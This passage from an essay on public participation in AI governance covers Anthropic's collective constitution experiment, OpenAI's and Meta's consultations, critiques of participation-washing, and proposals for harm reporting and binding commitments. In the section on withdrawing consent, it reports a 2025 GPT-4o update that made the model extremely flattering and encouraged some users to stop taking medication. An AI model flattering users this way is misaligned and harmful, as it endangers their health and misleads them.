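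The argument also applies only to a company that slows down alone, so it is no reason to oppose a law that would bind domestic rivals equally. Foreign competitors are a better reason to be cautious about such a law, because an American law might not apply to a laboratory in China. But a company that takes that problem seriously should support the kind of international agreement Burnham wants, with inspections strict enough to catch a country that cheats.

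## Developers' experiments in asking the public

Others ran the polls in the previous section, and AI developers were free to ignore them. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also consulted the public themselves. Participants voted on rules for a chatbot, ranked its answers or debated how it should behave.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic trained a small experimental chatbot on rules chosen by members of the public. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which develops ways for the public to guide new technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they recruited a group of 1,002 adults that matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

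Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. The organizers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants contributed 1,127. CIP then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275.

Polis looks for groups of people who vote alike. It places everyone on a two-dimensional map, with similar voters close together, and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares:

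score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

They kept the highest-scoring statements. This is a form of bridging, which means favouring proposals that people on different sides accept. In an invented example that shows how bridging differs from majority voting, the large group makes up 80% of participants.

| | Support in large group | Support in small group | Support overall | Score |
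|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Second statement | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

A majority vote would put the first statement ahead. Bridging ranks the second higher because it multiplies the two groups' levels of support, so low support in either group pulls the score down. Even if everyone in the large group backed the first statement, its score would reach only 0.20. The argument for this method is that everyone will have to use the same chatbot, and most of the small group would have little reason to accept a rule that only the large group wanted.

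Neither statement would have entered the constitution, because the lowest qualifying score was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to reach that score. The researchers chose the cutoff to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which had 95, rather than for its fairness.

Such a high bar excludes most controversial rules. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, lists two opposing rules that were left out because participants disagreed about them. One would have the AI put the common good above individual rights, and the other would have it do the reverse. Participants also didn't say which principle should take priority when two conflict, so Huang and colleagues left that to the model. The public therefore settled only the questions on which it largely agreed, leaving the harder ones to the developer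 and its model.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is too broad, because the bridging formula protects a minority whose members vote alike on many subjects. But the formula does not protect people who are scattered across the groups. Suppose one in ten participants in each of the two groups has a disability, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and enter the constitution. The researchers would not have noticed, because they chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy reasons.

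### What the public's rules changed

The researchers rewrote the chosen statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. The chatbot then learns from many such choices which kind of answer to give. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's text and the other using Anthropic's.

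About half the ideas in the two texts overlapped. The public's text put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model based on the public's text explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These models are now several generations old, and the measured differences between them were small. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for stereotypes, with an especially large improvement on disability. Human raters found Anthropic's version slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to preferring it in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, but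 Anthropic's announcement reports no significant difference.

The experiment showed that a public text could replace a company's without making a small model noticeably worse. It gave much weaker evidence that participants got the behaviour they had voted for, because nobody tested directly whether the model obeyed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out this gap again more than a year later. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from this research, about disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, a commercial product.

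### Ranking a chatbot's answers

OpenAI began by funding other teams' experiments. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law", and nearly 1,000 teams applied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one of the ten winners found chatbot guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccines. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced results they strongly opposed.

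The teams also found reasons to be wary of quick consultations. Many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so a company that consults only them will probably underestimate opposition. The Philippine news organization Rappler had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in languages such as Tagalog.

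OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The company later ran another exercise on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the results. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

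OpenAI then had one of its models read the Spec and rank the same answers. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with participants even where the Spec gave it little guidance. The disagreements, which are more informative, were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

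Researchers and an automated procedure turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI gave some good reasons for not simply following the rankings. A participant might approve of an erotic story without thinking about children's safety, or of a political message without considering how a million personalized versions could affect an election. But OpenAI had chosen to show people one conversation at a time, and it could have described those dangers and asked for their views. It acknowledged that later work should give people more context and more time to deliberate. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that the company is still investing in collective alignment.

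### Meta's deliberative polls

Participants in these exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI did not discuss the questions with one another. Meta used deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed to find out what people would want if they had balanced information and time to talk. Organizers survey a representative sample, give its members briefing materials and divide them into small groups. The groups discuss the issue and question experts with opposing views, and then everyone answers the survey again.

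The organizers also survey a comparison group that does not deliberate. Suppose support for a rule rises from 40% to 55% among participants, but from 40% to 45% in the comparison group. About ten points of the participants' increase come from the deliberation, and the other five from something else, such as the news.

In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Majorities in each country accepted chatbots that behave like humans or draw on a user's past conversations, as long as users know about it. A forum on AI agents followed in 2024 with participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Rose (2026) says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the programme has since grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people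 around the world how to design AI.

Rose, who used to work at Meta, speaks well of the forums but writes that many early consultations on AI were seen as "nice to have" and were easily kept apart from the real decisions. Meta's 2023 results can't show whether its forum had more influence than that, because participants approved features that the company had commercial reasons to build anyway. A majority against humanlike chatbots would have been a better test.

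### How a system behaves, but not whether to release it

None of these exercises let participants decide whether a company should release a system. Participants in the collective constitution chose rules for a chatbot, and those in OpenAI's exercise ranked four answers, none of which was to withhold the model. Huang and colleagues write that their method does not address organizational or governance decisions, and that presenting it as suitable for them could do harm.

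In an earlier exercise, some participants wanted to discuss more than a chatbot's behaviour. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans completed a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They chose between two endings at a time, and software ranked all 136 endings by how often participants chose each one.

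CIP wanted to learn which dangers researchers should test for. It wrote 92 of the 136 endings itself, but participants wrote the five most popular. The most popular was that people should fully understand AI and not rely too much on something they don't understand, and the second was that there should be sufficient regulation. Participants ranked oversight, understanding and governance above every specific danger, so they cared more about who would control AI than about which test to build next.

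OpenAI had agreed to "consider and respond to" the results, and six participants met its staff to discuss them. But CIP had removed a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" because CIP could not act on it. This was reasonable in an exercise about designing tests, since the statement could not be turned into a test, but the removal also meant that participants could not vote to stop AI development.

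These consultations would have helped more with some of the earlier disputes than with others. Luka could have asked Replika's users how their companions should behave. But San Francisco residents disagreed about whether robotaxis should be on their streets at all, and Palestinians had an interest in whether the archive of their calls should exist. Changing how the software behaved would not have settled either question.

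The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 will be closer to release decisions, because they will work inside the companies. An evaluator can find out whether an unreleased model helps people build weapons, which a thousand members of the public could not. But evaluators are experts, and nobody chose them to represent the people at risk. If they find that a model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, they cannot tell from their training whether the public should accept that risk.

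A company could have evaluators explain the danger and the benefits to a randomly selected panel, answer its questions, and let the panel say whether the risk is worth taking. This would follow Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule that experts should influence decisions by persuading people.

### Whether participation is decoration

In their 2020 paper *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which an organization points to the people it involved as proof that its product is fair, even if it gave them no power and little or no pay. Governments do this too. Amsterdam overruled advice from welfare recipients. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, cite evaluations of the city's AI policies which found that participation often came late and served "primarily consultative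 or legitimizing purposes".

The developers can answer that they changed some rules and published their data, so outsiders can check the results. These steps have some substance, but the changes required little sacrifice from the companies. The best evidence of public influence would be a case where a company did something participants wanted even though it hurt the company's interests, such as delaying a release. None of these exercises provides such a case, and most could not have, because the company or its partner had already decided what to ask.

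Sponsors have a lot of influence through that choice. They also choose the examples, the briefing materials and the statements to remove. Anthropic and CIP deserve credit for publishing a long list of their own judgement calls, but critics can use the list to find bias only afterwards. A sponsor could prevent more bias by letting an independent body write the questions and letting participants add the option of not building or not releasing the system.

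The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a more basic objection in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that the case for more participation is weak because AI does not generally raise the kind of problem that requires democratic legitimacy. Where AI does need public control, legislatures and agencies already exist to provide it, so more participation would be largely redundant. He adds that participation takes time and money, which some people can spare more easily than others, and that the public has its own moral blind spots. He would rather make the existing institutions that carry out and administer decisions more democratic.

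His first point is persuasive for much of what these consultations covered. People don't need to vote on how friendly a chatbot should be if they can adjust it or choose another. The point is much weaker for Smart Check or the Israeli army's archive, where a state used AI to exercise power over people who could not refuse. His second point depends on whether existing institutions have taken up the question. California's had, though imperfectly, but no American law requires a permit to release a frontier model. The time consultations take is a reason to save large ones for important decisions, and to choose participants at random and pay them, since volunteers will mostly be people with time to spare.

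### Small samples and elected governments

A random sample of 1,000 Americans measures national opinion to within about three percentage points, so whom the organizers leave out matters more than the number of participants. Anthropic's participants all lived in the United States, and they had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The organizers added the second requirement because people in the pilot who knew nothing about the subject wrote statements that made no sense. But it also excluded people who had never discussed AI, even though they could lose their jobs to it.

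OpenAI included more countries, but about a third of its participants lived in the United States. That left roughly 670 people in 18 other countries, an average of about 37 in each. A sample that small has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, too wide to show what Kenyans or Chileans want. Participants also had to read English. The results can show that some disagreement exists, but OpenAI would need a much larger sample from each country to know how opinion differs between them.

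A company's panel could also conflict with an elected government. The main danger is that the company resists new laws by telling legislators it has already asked the people. Legislators should not accept that argument, since voters can remove them but not the company or its panel. A panel that asks the company to be more careful than the law requires creates much less conflict.

Rose suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that would move from giving input to overseeing companies. If a legislature created the council and set its powers, the council would have a mandate that a company's own forum lacks. It could also hear from people who tend to be neglected in elections, such as welfare recipients.

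### Levels of democratic control

Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies and their critics ask how much power a democratic process has over a particular decision, instead of whether AI is "democratic". They describe a series of levels. At the lowest, a company decides alone. At a higher level, it consults the public and considers the answer, and at a level above that, the public's decision is binding. At the highest, a democratic system also controls which questions come up for decision, so the company can't keep an awkward subject off the agenda.

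On a scale of how much power participants have over a decision, the CIP exercise on risks and OpenAI's work on the Model Spec belong near the bottom, since OpenAI promised only to consider the results. The collective constitution is harder to place because participants' votes largely determined the text, but only for an experimental model that Anthropic didn't plan to sell. A binding vote on a minor question may give people less influence than advice on an important one, so anyone who uses such a scale should name the decision along with the level.

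The levels also help check a company's claims. If a developer says the public helped shape its product, a reporter can ask which decision the public made and whether the company could have overruled it. In every exercise described here, the company kept the power to decide what went into its products.

### Withdrawing consent after release

Consultation before release can't cover problems that nobody has foreseen. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that consent in a democracy is continuous, so people must be able to withdraw it from a system already in use. They propose letting anyone affected by an AI system report harm, including non-users such as a user's relatives. Whoever runs the scheme would combine the reports, look for patterns and act when one suggests the system is at fault.

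Dai and colleagues use the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines as their model. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, but an unusual number of reports led to an investigation, and breaking them down by age and sex helped show that the risk was mainly to younger men. By contrast, the federal system for complaints about banks sends each complaint to the bank, which must respond. Academic researchers have found patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no law or enforcement action that came from these patterns. Solving individual cases helps the customers who complained, but it may leave the cause in place.

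Complaints about AI already have some effect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o extremely flattering. The model encouraged some users to stop taking their medication, people posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Users on Reddit also described people who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, but those stories did not lead to as quick a response. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because the stories were harder to turn into a widely shared post, though the problem was also harder to fix.

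OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained about its flattery. Just over three months later, complaints from other users persuaded the company to bring GPT-4o back. Both groups may have been right about their own experience. A company that responds to whoever complains loudest can't tell how many people a model helps or harms. An organized reporting system would give it better evidence.

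Such a system has to allow for some groups being more likely than others to report the problems they have. Suppose callers with impaired speech report problems with the ambulance software from the first section four times as often as other callers. They may be more likely to report a problem when they have one. But if they are at most twice as likely to do so, they must still be having problems at least twice as often. If the administrator states that assumption, others can judge whether it is plausible.

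The method also has serious limits, several of which Dai and colleagues acknowledge. Organized groups can flood the system with false reports, and people who don't know about it won't report anything. A developer that runs the system can ignore or hide the results. An independent charity has less reason to hide them, but it can't change the product and may run out of money. Reports also leave out benefits, since a man whose ambulance came two minutes sooner has no complaint to file.

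A person who reports harm has not yet withdrawn consent, just as a tenant who complains to the landlord about a broken boiler has not ended the lease. Reports would amount to a withdrawal only if enough of them forced the company to suspend or change the system. They also come too late to prevent irreversible harm, so a company could not rely on them for a model that might cause a catastrophe.

### Promises that would give consultation weight

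A developer that wants its consultations to count would have to give up some control before it knows the answers. It could commit itself to the following:

1. Name the decision that is open, including whether and when to release the system, and say what result would change the company's plans.
2. Let an independent body choose the participants, write the questions and brief the panel, using the outside evaluators' findings.
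3. Report the answers of the people most at risk separately, so that a large majority with little at stake cannot hide them.
4. Follow the result unless the law forbids it or a specific danger makes it unsafe, and publish the reasons for any exception by a fixed date.
5. Keep taking reports after release, and agree in advance on the number and kind that would suspend the system.

The fourth promise is the hardest to believe, because a company that makes its own policy can usually change it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep particular posts, is a partial precedent. Meta funds the board through a separate trust and has agreed to carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. But the board's wider policy recommendations are only advisory, so Meta still controls its own rules. The example shows that a company can bind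 itself, though it is likely to do so only narrowly.

A power to delay a release would be easier to defend than a veto, because a release is worth far more to a company than one post, and a panel drawn from one country should not be able to keep a medical tool from the rest of the world forever. The panel might delay a release for 60 days, during which the company would have to fix the problem or answer the objection in public. The panel would then vote again. To make the delay enforceable, the company could write it into a contract with an independent trust that has the right to sue, or ask a regulator to make it a condition of approval. A rival not bound by the delay could release a model during those 60 days, so a company might reasonably agree to it only if a law imposed it on everyone.
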